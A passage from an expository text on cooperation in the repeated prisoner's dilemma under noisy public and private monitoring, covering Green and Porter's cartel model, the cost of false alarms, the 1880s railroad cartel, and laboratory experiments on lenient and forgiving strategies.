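Tit-for-tat lost more places when the field of programs changed than when noise was added to the larger field. Champion's program, the most forgiving of those whose rules are described here, kept falling in the rankings as errors became more frequent. Generous strategies did better in a more cooperative field. When Knight and colleagues added only the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, without noise, the programs cooperated in 73 percent of their moves. A generous strategy from the newer set came first, and generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 came third, one place ahead of tit-for-tat.

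### Limits of tournament evidence

These scores are averages over opponents, and they give strategies that nobody would use the same weight as strategies that real players would use. Someone facing a single rival needs to know what that rival is likely to do. Fudenberg and colleagues found that lenient strategies were successful among their human subjects, but that success depends on how those subjects played, just as a program's rank depends on the other entries.

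Tournament programs also cannot learn from one game to the next. Under Harper and colleagues' rules, they cannot recognize an opponent or observe other games, so an exploiter meets every new opponent without a reputation. Authors cannot withdraw a program that keeps losing. Wu and Axelrod partly addressed this with an ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well become more common in later rounds of competition. A strategy that depends on exploitable opponents can then do well at first and decline as those opponents disappear.

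Finally, a program loses only points, which it can win back in another game. Au and Nau's best entry could wait for more than four violations of a rule because each one made little difference to its score over 200 rounds. If a single successful defection could do irreparable harm, waiting that long might be a mistake, even if it produced the highest average score.

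## What false alarms cost when cooperation rests on punishment

Tournament entrants had to guess how harshly to punish a defection, but game theorists have worked out how harsh the punishment needs to be when both players see the same noisy signal. Some punishment must follow a bad signal, or players would gain by cheating. False alarms trigger the same punishment, so cooperators are sometimes punished even if nobody ever cheats.

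### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. The firms cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which also depends on random shifts in demand.

The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its restricted share. If the price falls below the trigger, they all raise output to the level at which no firm could increase its current profit by changing its own output alone. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price, and then the firms restrict output again.

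A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. Cooperation holds if the expected loss from a price war cancels the gain from producing a little more. No firm then cheats, yet weak demand still sets off price wars. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5 percent chance in any normal week of falling low enough to trigger a price war, which lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

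Each firm in the model can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat and that a low price therefore reflects low demand. The firms still raise output after a low price, because each does best to raise its own output once the others do, and because overproducing would pay and the agreement would collapse if firms ignored low prices. This explains why no single firm holds back, but not why the firms don't meet after a price drop and agree to carry on as before. They would all gain from such an amnesty, but if they expected one, the trigger price would not deter overproduction. The model therefore works only if the firms can refrain from renegotiating.

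Before 1984, economists usually took a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel had broken down or was fighting off a new competitor. Some concluded that governments had little need to intervene in such industries. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars could instead be part of a stable cartel. They acknowledged that their assumptions were restrictive. The industry must be stable over time, everything except each firm's own output must be public, and the price must be imperfect evidence of what firms do. Firms can change only their output, so they cannot punish one suspect without punishing everyone.

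### The smallest punishment that deters cheating

The loss from false alarms can be calculated exactly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 point a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, and a player who cheats on a cooperator earns 1 + g. After each round both players see the same signal, which is bad with probability f if both cooperated and d if one cheated. Each bad signal permanently ends cooperation with probability φ.

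Let W be the total number of points that a player expects while cooperation lasts. The player earns 1 point now and expects W again if the game continues, which has probability δ, and the signal does not end cooperation:

W = 1 + δ(1 − φf)W

Cheating once gains g points. It also raises the chance that cooperation ends from φf to φd, at an expected cost of δφ(d − f)W. It is enough to check a single act of cheating, because a player who cheats and escapes punishment faces the same choice in the next round. The smallest φ that deters cheating makes the cost equal to the gain:

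δφ(d − f)W = g, or δφW = g/(d − f)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

(1 − δ)W = 1 − g·f/(d − f)

A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the left-hand side is the expected payoff per round. Calling it V,

V = 1 − g·f/(d − f)

The corresponding φ satisfies δφV(d − f) = (1 − δ)g. If φ would have to exceed 1, even guaranteed punishment is too weak to deter cheating.

The loss also equals g/(d/f − 1). It depends only on the temptation g and the ratio d/f, which is how many times more likely a bad signal is after cheating than after honest play. If d/f is 1 + g or less, no punishment of this kind can sustain cooperation.

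V does not depend on how patient the players are, as long as they are patient enough to keep φ at or below 1. More patient players can punish less often, but each punishment then destroys more value, and the two effects cancel.

### A worked example

In the public monitoring condition of Aoyagi and colleagues, g is 5/14 and δ is 0.9. Both players see the same two signals, one about each player, and each signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose they count a round as bad if either signal is bad. If both cooperate, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9², so f is 0.19. If one cheats, the round counts as good only if the signal about the cheater is wrong and the other is right, so d is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91.

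Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that players who defect forever after the first bad signal earn 0.369 points a round. They note that ending cooperation with only a small probability after a bad signal would be more efficient, but they do not give a figure. With their parameters, the formula gives a probability φ of about 6 percent and a payoff of about 0.906.

Ending cooperation at the first bad signal punishes cheating far more than deterrence requires. A player who cheats gains 0.36 points but loses an expected 2.39. The excess harms honest pairs, because 63 percent of them enter the punishment phase before the game ends, compared with 9 percent when φ is 6 percent.

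At the smallest φ, cheating and cooperating are equally good, so cautious players would want a somewhat higher φ. Doubling φ to 12 percent makes the loss from cheating 1.8 times the gain, but reduces the payoff to 0.83.

The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates, with g and δ unchanged.

| Chance that each signal is wrong | f | d | Payoff if the first bad signal ends cooperation | Smallest φ that deters | Payoff with that φ |
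|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 6% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 11% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 41% | 0.35 |
| 35% | 0.58 | 0.77 | Cheating pays | None | None |

Noise increases the losses from strict punishment, but it also raises the minimum punishment needed for deterrence. Players need to punish only 1 in 25 bad signals when the error rate is 1 percent, but 2 in 5 when it is 30 percent. They can safely let bad signals pass only to the extent that the full punishment exceeds what deterrence requires, and noisier signals reduce that excess.

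### Changing the punishment or the alarm

The calculation assumes a random device that both players can see, such as a published lottery number. If each tossed a private coin, one might end cooperation while the other continued. The calculation also assumes permanent punishment, but the players can sustain cooperation without either assumption. They can both defect for one round after every bad signal, ignore that round's signals and then cooperate again. With the parameters of Aoyagi and colleagues, this deters cheating and yields 0.854 points a round, more than twice as much as permanent punishment after the first bad signal. If they use a shared random device to impose the one-round punishment after only 61 percent of bad signals, they earn 0.906, the same as when 6 percent of bad signals end cooperation permanently. The expected loss after a bad signal is the same in both cases, and deterrence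 depends only on that loss.

False alarms lower payoffs further when players face different temptations. The punishment has to be strong enough to deter the more tempted player, and both players suffer it after a false alarm. In this example, doubling g for one player lowers the payoff of both from 0.906 to 0.81.

Choosing a better alarm can help more than adjusting the punishment. Suppose the players react only when the signals about both of them are bad in the same round. This happens in 1 percent of rounds if both cooperate and 9 percent if one cheats, so cheating makes the alarm 9 times as likely, compared with 4.8 times for the original alarm. Ending cooperation after 52 percent of these double alarms deters cheating and yields 0.955 points a round.

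Under this rule, cheating sets off no alarm in 91 percent of rounds, but it still isn't worthwhile because a cheat stands to lose so much when the alarm does sound. The rule therefore works only if future rounds matter enough to the players. If δ were below about 0.82, even certain punishment after a double alarm would be too weak to deter cheating, and the players would have to go back to more frequent alarms.

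### Two theorems about public signals

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a general method for finding the payoffs players can achieve. In their method, each signal leads to a promised future payoff, which rewards or penalizes play in the current round. A set of payoffs is self-generating if players can reach every payoff in it through their current moves and promised future payoffs from the same set, with nobody gaining by deviating. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, so theorists can solve a one-round problem instead of checking every possible history. The result covers players who value later rounds less than earlier ones and do not randomize their moves.

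Abreu and colleagues also proved a bang-bang property, which means the players need only extreme promises. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) explain in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma always treat each other alike, they can reach their highest equilibrium payoff with a version of grim, in which cooperation either continues in full or ends for good. The best version of grim punishes only the most incriminating signals, so this result is consistent with the poor payoff of 0.369. If the signal takes many values, as a price does, the players can set a suitable threshold. If it takes only a few, they may also need a random device. The theorem does not require extreme punishment, and milder penalties sometimes do equally well, as the one-round punishment does here.

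In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved that sufficiently patient players can avoid almost all of the loss from false alarms if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. In a prisoner's dilemma with such signals, the players can get as close as they like to full cooperation if δ is close enough to 1.

When players know whom to suspect, they can punish with a fine, which transfers points to the other player. The experiment of Aoyagi and colleagues did not allow payments, but suppose each player had to pay the other 0.45 points after a bad signal about the payer. Cheating raises a player's chance of paying from 10 to 90 percent, so it adds 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36 points, to the expected fine, which equals the gain from cheating. If both players cooperate, each pays in one round out of ten on average and receives a payment equally often, so false alarms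 don't lower their average earnings of 1 point a round. Both players can see whether a fine has been paid, so they can threaten to end cooperation over an unpaid fine without risking a false alarm.

A fine avoids the loss of points that mutual defection causes, because it only transfers points between players. Real cartels have used such transfers. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members shared sales figures and moved profits among themselves by buying from one another.

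Without money, the suspect can cooperate while the other player defects, as in contrite tit-for-tat. In this game, the pair then loses 1 point a round, half of what it loses when both defect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed that very patient players can do better by aiming for slightly less than full cooperation, which leaves room to shift future payoffs from the suspect to the other player. With a longer future, the shift in each round can be smaller, so the players can aim closer to full cooperation.

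The theorem does not apply to two identical firms that see only a market price, because the price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces. The firms can only punish both or neither, so the loss from false alarms remains however patient they are. Even when signals identify the cheater, a result proved for discount factors δ close to 1 may not hold at 0.9. Both theorems also assume that the players see the same signals, so neither covers private monitoring.

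### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested Green and Porter's model on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast before the United States outlawed such agreements. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between collusion and competition. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison 1994) examined what set off the price wars.

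In a 2022 lecture at MIT, Ellison described how the cartel worked. Its organizer, Albert Fink, set the official price and hired people to count the railcars leaving Chicago, so the members knew how much each railroad carried, but not whether a rival was giving shippers secret discounts. An unusually large share of the traffic might mean a railroad was cheating, or only that more grain happened to be going to its port.

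Porter found that a model with two patterns of pricing fitted the data much better than a model with one. According to Ellison, the price averaged 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative periods and 16 cents in price wars, which took up about 28 percent of the weeks. Green and Porter's model predicts such switches between cooperation and price wars, but a cartel that kept breaking down and re-forming could also have produced them.

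To separate these explanations, Ellison tested whether price wars tended to follow suspicious patterns of demand. Price wars were more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share or after total demand had been unusually high, though the statistical evidence was marginal. He estimated that each week, cooperation had about a 3 percent chance of giving way to a price war and a price war had about a 7 percent chance of ending, which implies that price wars lasted 14 or 15 weeks on average.

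The estimated response was too weak to deter cheating. In Ellison's illustration, a railroad could gain 10 percent in market share by undercutting its rivals, while the probability of a price war rose by only a few percent. In the formula's terms, φ(d − f) was too small. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars. He may also have relied on evidence that Ellison's variables measured poorly, which would make his response look weaker in the estimates than it was. With only 8 to 11 price wars in the data, it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

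Ellison also found periods of suspiciously high demand, which suggest that some railroads gave secret discounts. This favors the view that Fink was too lenient, and it departs from Green and Porter's model, in which no firm ever cheats. In *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009) added data on the grain market and the cost of other transport. They concluded that unexpected shocks in the commodity market had triggered the cartel's unstable periods, which is closer to the model. The two findings are compatible, since a cartel that can't see its members' prices may overlook some secret discounts and also start price wars over shifts in demand that no member caused.

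## Experiments in which both players see the same noisy signal

Ellison could not see which railroads had given secret discounts, so he had to infer cheating from patterns of demand. In a laboratory, the experimenter records every move and sets the amount of noise. Two laboratory experiments measured how people cooperate when both players see the same noisy signal. In one, the signal was a number resembling a market price. In the other, players saw each other's moves after a computer had reversed some of them.

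### A price with adjustable noise

Aoyagi and Fréchette based their 2009 experiment on Green and Porter's model of a cartel. They recruited 240 students at Ohio State University, who chose between low output (cooperating) and high output (defecting). Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other 15. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9.

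Both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The computer added a random error whose typical size depended on the treatment. Players learned their earnings only after the game ended, so they could not use them to work out what their partner had done.

The experiment used five noise levels, ranging from no noise to infinite noise, where subjects saw no number. A control group played without noise but changed partners after every round, so its members had no ongoing relationship to protect.

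The formula for the payoff lost to false alarms gives V, the highest payoff an equilibrium can support when both players behave alike. Cheating gains 3 points, a third of the 9-point difference between joint cooperation and joint defection, so g is 1/3. The strongest evidence of cheating is a very low number. With low noise, such a number is 7.4 times as likely after one player cheats as after both cooperate, so V = 1 − (1/3)/(7.4 − 1), or about 0.95. With medium noise, the ratio is 1.65 and V falls to 0.49. With high noise, the ratio is 1.22, below the minimum of 1 + g, so no equilibrium supports cooperation.

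The table compares these limits with subjects' average earnings, on a scale where 0 means both players always defect and 1 means both always cooperate. The averages exclude the early games, in which subjects were still learning. A round in which only one player cooperates counts as 0.61, so the averages are not exactly cooperation rates.

| Noise | Chance of a number below 18 if both cooperate | Highest equilibrium payoff | Average payoff |
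|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low | 7% | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High | 41% | 0 | 0.467 |
| Infinite | No number shown | 0 | 0.270 |
| None, new partner every round | Not applicable | 0 | 0.418 |

Payoffs fell with each increase in noise. All six groups started at about the same level and had diverged by the third game. Payoffs then rose with experience where an equilibrium could support cooperation and fell where none could. By the last game, 85 percent of subjects in the first three treatments in the table opened with cooperation, compared with 41 percent in the other three. Dal Bó and Fréchette found a similar divergence in games without noise.

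The theoretical maximum predicted cooperation poorly. Subjects earned less than the maximum with little or no noise and more in every other treatment. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results. When players mostly cooperate in the best equilibrium, a mistake is usually a defection that sets off punishment. When the best equilibrium is to defect, a mistake is usually cooperation, which raises earnings. The maximum also applies only to players who cooperate in order to earn more. Subjects in the control group often cooperated even though they could not gain by it. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute this partly to the experiment's payoffs, which they had chosen to encourage cooperation.

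### How subjects responded to the price

Aoyagi and Fréchette fitted threshold rules to subjects' choices to find out how they used the number. In the most general version, a player stopped cooperating when the number fell below one threshold and resumed when it rose above another, and both thresholds could depend on the player's own last move. A much simpler rule, cooperating if the latest number was above a single threshold and defecting otherwise, fitted about as well in all but the medium-noise treatment.

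This rule is forgiving because one high number is enough to restore cooperation, and a lower threshold makes it more lenient. When noise is low and both players use a threshold of 18, there is a 6.8 percent chance that a low number ends cooperation after a round in which both cooperate. There is the same chance that a high number restores cooperation after a round in which both defect. Lowering the threshold to 16 changes these chances to 0.9 percent and 50 percent, so the pair has fewer price wars and recovers from them sooner. But it also reduces the chance that a player who cheats once sets off a price war, from 50 percent to 6.8 percent.

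Subjects kept cooperating after lower numbers when there was more noise. The estimates imply that with low noise, a subject who always started by cooperating typically continued as long as the number was above about 15.4. With medium noise, the threshold was about 6.4, although this simple rule fits that treatment less well. In theory, the best thresholds are 15.6 with low noise and 14.2 with medium noise, even with permanent punishment to deter cheating. Subjects were therefore much more tolerant with medium noise than an equilibrium allows, which may explain why they earned more than the theoretical maximum.

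Without noise, subjects responded to defection strongly enough to deter cheating. They cooperated 94 percent of the time after joint cooperation, but 43 percent of the time after cooperating with a partner who had defected. A player who cheated once and then returned to cooperation would gain 3 points and lose about 4.6 in the next round.

In most treatments, subjects used the same threshold whether or not they had just defected, even though their defection lowered the number by 2 on average. Aoyagi and Fréchette conclude that subjects treated the number more as a cue for switching together than as evidence about the partner. This is reasonable under public monitoring, because the partner has seen the same low number and may be about to react to it.

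A single threshold can miss information when there is more than one signal. Suppose there is a public signal of each player's action, and the two signals are always both right or both wrong. The signals then disagree only if exactly one player has cheated, so players who punish only disagreement never punish mutual cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed an experiment to test whether people can exploit correlated signals. In one treatment, the correlation makes full cooperation an equilibrium.

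### Moves that a computer sometimes reverses

In the Harvard experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues varied both the value of cooperation and the noise. Their 384 subjects took part in 18 sessions and earned $22 on average. Cooperating always cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. At an error rate of 1/8, always defecting is the only equilibrium when the ratio is 1.5, but the three higher ratios also allow cooperative ones. Two further treatments used the highest ratio with an error rate of 1/16 or with no errors.

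Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency by counting how often a player still cooperated in the round after their partner defected, when both had cooperated in every round until then. They measured forgiveness by counting how often players returned to cooperation after they had started out cooperating, met a defection and then defected themselves in the latest round. The results come from the last four games of each session.

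| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The authors' version of the paper gives leniency at the lowest ratio as 17 percent in the text and 29 percent in a table. Both are less than half the figures for the higher ratios.

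Cooperation and leniency both rose sharply between the ratios of 1.5 and 2, where cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Risk dominance, which helps to predict cooperation in games without noise, was less useful in this experiment. Tit-for-tat risk-dominates always defect at 2.5 but not at 2, yet first-round cooperation was nearly the same at both ratios. Cooperation over all rounds did rise, from 49 to 61 percent, which Fudenberg and colleagues link to forgiveness being more common at 2.5.

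Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in their 2016 project *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, which is the usual criterion for a successful replication. This supports the effect they tested, but a yes-or-no criterion cannot confirm the more detailed estimates of who used which strategy.

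### Inferring strategies from choices

To estimate those shares, Fudenberg and colleagues used a method developed by Dal Bó and Fréchette. They began with 20 candidate strategies, some from theory and others suggested by what subjects said after the experiment about how they had played. Many subjects said they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and retaliated only after two or three.

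The method estimates the share of subjects using each strategy and the rate of mistakes. It assumes that each subject follows one strategy throughout the last four games but occasionally chooses the wrong move. The researchers could distinguish these mistakes from the computer's reversals because they could see which move each subject had chosen.

At the highest ratio and an error rate of 1/8, the estimated rate of mistakes was about 9 percent. Each additional choice that fits a strategy therefore makes that strategy about ten times as likely, since 0.91/0.09 is about 10. If 30 of a subject's 32 choices fit tit-for-two-tats and 26 fit tit-for-tat, the four additional matches make tit-for-two-tats roughly 10,000 times as likely as tit-for-tat.

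Noise makes it easier to infer players' strategies from their choices, because even cooperators have to respond to accidental defections. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, it estimated the share of players using each strategy fairly accurately.

It can still miss or mislabel some behavior:

- It may overlook a strategy that fewer than about 5 percent of subjects use.
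- It assigns players with an unlisted strategy to whichever listed one comes closest. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, shows up as tit-for-three-tats. When the researchers allowed for random strategies, most of the leniency still appeared to come from players who remembered more than one round.
- It cannot distinguish long punishments from endless ones, because games lasted only about eight rounds on average. Some of the players it classifies as grim may have intended to forgive after three or more rounds.

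In a separate test that did not rely on the list of strategies, the partner's move two rounds earlier helped predict a subject's choice under noise, even after controlling for the latest round, but had no significant effect without noise. Using the list, the researchers estimated that strategies based on at most one past round made up 76 percent of play in experiments without noise but only 33 percent in their own noisy treatments. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that subjects used more complex and more lenient strategies under imperfect monitoring.

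Always cooperate counts as lenient in these estimates, which matters most when there is no noise. At the highest ratio, lenient strategies had a combined share of 40 percent without errors, 82 percent at an error rate of 1/16 and 63 percent at 1/8. Always cooperate made up 24 percentage points of the share without errors, none at 1/16 and 6 at 1/8. Excluding it, the lenient share rose from 16 percent without errors to 82 percent at 1/16, where tit-for-three-tats accounted for 42 percent of play.

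### Which strategies earned the most

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how well each strategy would have done against their subjects. They simulated 100,000 games between each pair of strategies and weighted the results by the estimated share of subjects using each strategy. Each cell in the table gives the expected points for a whole game at an error rate of 1/8, followed by the share of subjects using the strategy. Two-tits-for-tat responds to any defection by defecting twice.

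| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 (29%) | 8.53 (17%) | 11.33 (14%) | 21.04 (23%) |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 2.89 (14%) | 9.19 (0%) | 14.66 (5%) | 28.76 (0%) |
| Grim | 3.02 (14%) | 8.40 (7%) | 12.33 (11%) | 23.99 (4%) |
| Two-tits-for-tat | 2.87 (6%) | 8.59 (7%) | 13.58 (2%) | 27.08 (3%) |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 (19%) | 8.71 (6%) | 14.64 (9%) | 29.01 (7%) |
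| Grim-2 | 2.37 (6%) | 9.03 (18%) | 13.98 (2%) | 27.90 (5%) |
| Grim-3 | 1.79 (6%) | 9.02 (28%) | 14.67 (24%) | 29.23 (11%) |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 (5%) | 8.69 (0%) | 14.65 (17%) | 29.67 (20%) |
| Two-tits-for-two-tats | 1.86 (0%) | 8.89 (11%) | 14.72 (11%) | 29.62 (12%) |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 0.90 (1%) | 8.44 (3%) | 14.53 (5%) | 29.56 (9%) |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 (0%) | 6.92 (3%) | 13.27 (0%) | 28.13 (6%) |
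| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.72 (0%) | 6.34 (0%) | 12.05 (0%) | 25.36 (0%) |

At each of the three higher ratios, where the rewards were large enough to sustain cooperation, the highest-earning strategy in use was lenient. It was grim-2 at the first, two-tits-for-two-tats at the second and tit-for-two-tats at the third. At the lowest ratio, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, always defect earned the most and every lenient strategy earned much less.

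Even at the three higher ratios, the best lenient strategy beat tit-for-tat by only 4, 0.5 and 2 percent. The estimated shares have standard errors of up to 8 percentage points, so differences this small are not reliable. The gap between lenient strategies and grim was much larger, reaching 24 percent at the highest ratio.

At the highest ratio, grim earned 23.99 points, while grim-3 earned 29.23 through leniency alone and tit-for-tat earned 29.01 through forgiveness alone. Tit-for-two-tats, which combines the two, earned 29.67. In games this short, a player could avoid most of the loss from false alarms by ignoring isolated defections or by resuming cooperation afterward.

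These payoffs also depend on which strategies the other subjects used. At the three higher ratios, about four-fifths of subjects used strategies that started by cooperating, so a lenient player usually met a partner worth being patient with. In a population with more defectors, lenient players would lose more by being patient. Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium at any of the four ratios, and some strategies that exploit lenient partners would have earned slightly more than it did, although hardly anyone used them.

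The simulation changes one player's strategy and keeps everyone else's the same. It does not show what would happen if a whole group became more lenient, because the others could adapt. The experimenters also did not assign leniency at random, so they can't show that it caused higher earnings among the actual subjects. The recorded earnings are consistent with the simulation. Subjects classified as always defecting earned 0.9 points a round less than the rest at the highest ratio and 0.4 less at 2.5. They earned about the same at 2 and 0.1 more at 1.5.

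Lenient subjects did not appear to be unusually kind. In a follow-up task, subjects could give some of their money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to be lenient. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that leniency was mainly a way to earn more.

### Why a little noise did harm in only one experiment

Low noise reduced payoffs in the price experiment from 0.845 to 0.774 (p = 0.017). In the Harvard experiment, cooperation was 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 78 percent without errors, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.486). The temptation to cheat does not explain the contrast between the experiments, since g is 1/3 in both the price experiment and the Harvard game at the highest ratio. The continuation probabilities are also close, at 0.9 and 7/8.

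The players' responses to bad signals are a more likely reason. In the price experiment, subjects cooperated in the first round about equally often with no noise and with low noise (p = 0.630), so cooperation fell later in the game. They reacted mainly to the latest number, and one low number could make both players defect at the same time. In the Harvard experiment, occasional errors raised leniency from 42 to 77 percent and forgiveness from 19 to 47 percent. Subjects ignored many of the accidental defections or soon resumed cooperating after them, which may have offset the additional bad signals.

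The form of the signal may have encouraged this. Harvard subjects saw a separate move for each player, so they could count a partner's defections and wait for a second or third. They also knew when a reversal of their own move had caused the trouble. A low price, by contrast, did not show whether anyone was responsible, or who. Subjects could still have waited for two low prices in a row, but few seem to have done so.

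Leniency did not keep cooperation from falling under heavier noise. At an error rate of 1/8, Harvard subjects cooperated in 59 percent of rounds, although 76 percent still opened with cooperation, not significantly below the 83 percent without errors. In both experiments, moderate noise did little to stop people from trying to cooperate at first, and most of the decline in cooperation came after the opening round.

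The contrast between the experiments may also be partly due to chance. Aoyagi and Fréchette's p-value was calculated as if subjects were independent, although those in the same session played together. They ran only two sessions at each noise level, so a one-sided rank test comparing session averages at two noise levels can't produce a p-value below 1/6. The Harvard treatments without errors and with errors of 1/16 had only 48 and 58 subjects, so a modest decline could have gone undetected.

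### Learning from one partner to the next

In both experiments, subjects adjusted their opening moves with experience, but noise makes such learning harder. At an error rate of 1/8, Harvard subjects opened with cooperation 72 percent of the time if their previous partner had done so and 65 percent if that partner had defected. Some subjects hardly experimented. At the highest ratio, 16 percent defected in more than 85 percent of rounds, although always defecting earned about 30 percent less than tit-for-two-tats. Someone who never cooperates doesn't find out how partners would reward cooperation, and accidental reversals make the evidence even harder to interpret. A player who always uses grim has the same trouble discovering that leniency earns more.

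Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, built a model in which experience, payoffs and the continuation probability directly affect only the first move of each repeated game. After that, a player's choice depends only on what happened in the previous round. An earlier version, *Using Learning to Predict Average Cooperation* (2021), used data from 17 papers. On data it had not been fitted to, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as both less interpretable machine-learning algorithms and models with more parameters. It can also predict how cooperation would change if a session lasted longer.

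This is a plausible account of the price experiment, where groups that began at the same level moved apart as subjects gained experience. But the laboratory evidence that Fudenberg and Karreskog discuss in their 2022 slides on the model comes from games with perfectly observed actions. Noise may call for a different model of play after the first move. Many Harvard subjects waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, which a player who remembers only the previous round cannot do.

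## Experiments in which each player sees a different signal

In the price experiment, a subject who saw a low number knew that the partner had seen it too. When signals are private, players cannot tell whether their partner is about to retaliate, or whether the partner would understand why they themselves retaliated. Theorists found it hard to show that cooperation is possible under these conditions, but laboratory subjects have often cooperated.

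### Why a player should ignore a bad signal

Suppose A and B both play grim, and each is certain that the other does. The payoffs and parameters are those of Aoyagi and colleagues, as in the analysis of false alarms. A player who cooperates with a defector loses g = 5/14, δ is 0.9, and the error rate is 10 percent. Here, though, each player sees only the signal about the other.

After the first round, A receives a bad signal. Grim starts with cooperation, so A knows that the signal is false. B has not seen it, and there is a 90 percent chance that B received a good signal about A and will keep cooperating. If the game continues, A can expect about 1.34 further points from defecting from now on, as grim requires, and 3.58 from cooperating in the second round and only then going back to grim. Retaliation would only lead to mutual defection, so A should ignore the signal.

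B can reason in the same way, but if both ignore bad signals, neither has anything to lose by cheating. Public signals avoid this problem because both players see the same bad signal, and each does best to defect if the other does, as in a price war between firms.

A player therefore has a reason to act on a private signal only when the partner's action is in some doubt. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that any equilibrium with some cooperation must involve randomization, and they describe two ways theorists have constructed such equilibria.

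### Doubt about the partner's strategy

Tadashi Sekiguchi's solution, published in 1997, has each player choose at random between grim and always defect before the game starts. A bad signal is then evidence that the partner chose always defect. If players meet random partners, the mixture can be a population in which some people play grim and others always defect, so no individual has to randomize.

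With the parameters above, grim and always defect are equally good for a player who believes there is a 13 percent chance that the partner is playing grim. If this player cooperates in the first round, a good signal raises the estimated chance that the partner will cooperate in the next round to 52 percent, while a bad one lowers it to less than 2 percent. The player then does best to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, as grim requires.

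Grim can stop being the player's best strategy in later rounds. After good signals in the first two rounds, the estimate reaches 82 percent. A bad signal in the third round lowers it to 30 percent, which is still high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the player should ignore the signal rather than defect as grim requires. A second bad signal in a row would lower the estimate to 4 percent and justify defection.

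Theorists can restore the incentive to punish by splitting the game into several interleaved games. Rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on might form one game with its own history. The longer wait between its rounds makes future cooperation less valuable, so one bad signal can be enough to make a player stop cooperating. Bhaskar and Obara, in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, proved that strategies based on each player's beliefs about the other's strategy can come close to full cooperation if monitoring is accurate enough.

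### Making the partner indifferent

Two papers published in 2002, one by Michele Piccione and the other by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, offered a different solution. Each player randomizes so that the partner earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, whatever has happened before. Each player's strategy is then optimal whatever the other has observed, so players don't have to guess what their partners have seen. Sugaya (2012) notes that this rules out coordination failure in such an equilibrium.

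In the simplest version, a player cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one. Let ε be the error rate. Defecting gains a player g points now, but it lowers the chance that the partner receives a good signal from 1 − ε to ε. A good signal rather than a bad one raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by p − q, and the partner's cooperation is worth 1 + g points. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

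g = δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)(1 + g), or p − q = g/(δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g))

Aoyagi and colleagues call p − q "responsiveness". Under their parameters, it should be about 0.37 with noise and 0.29 without. Players have to respond more strongly to noisier signals because noise reduces the effect of cheating on what the partner sees.

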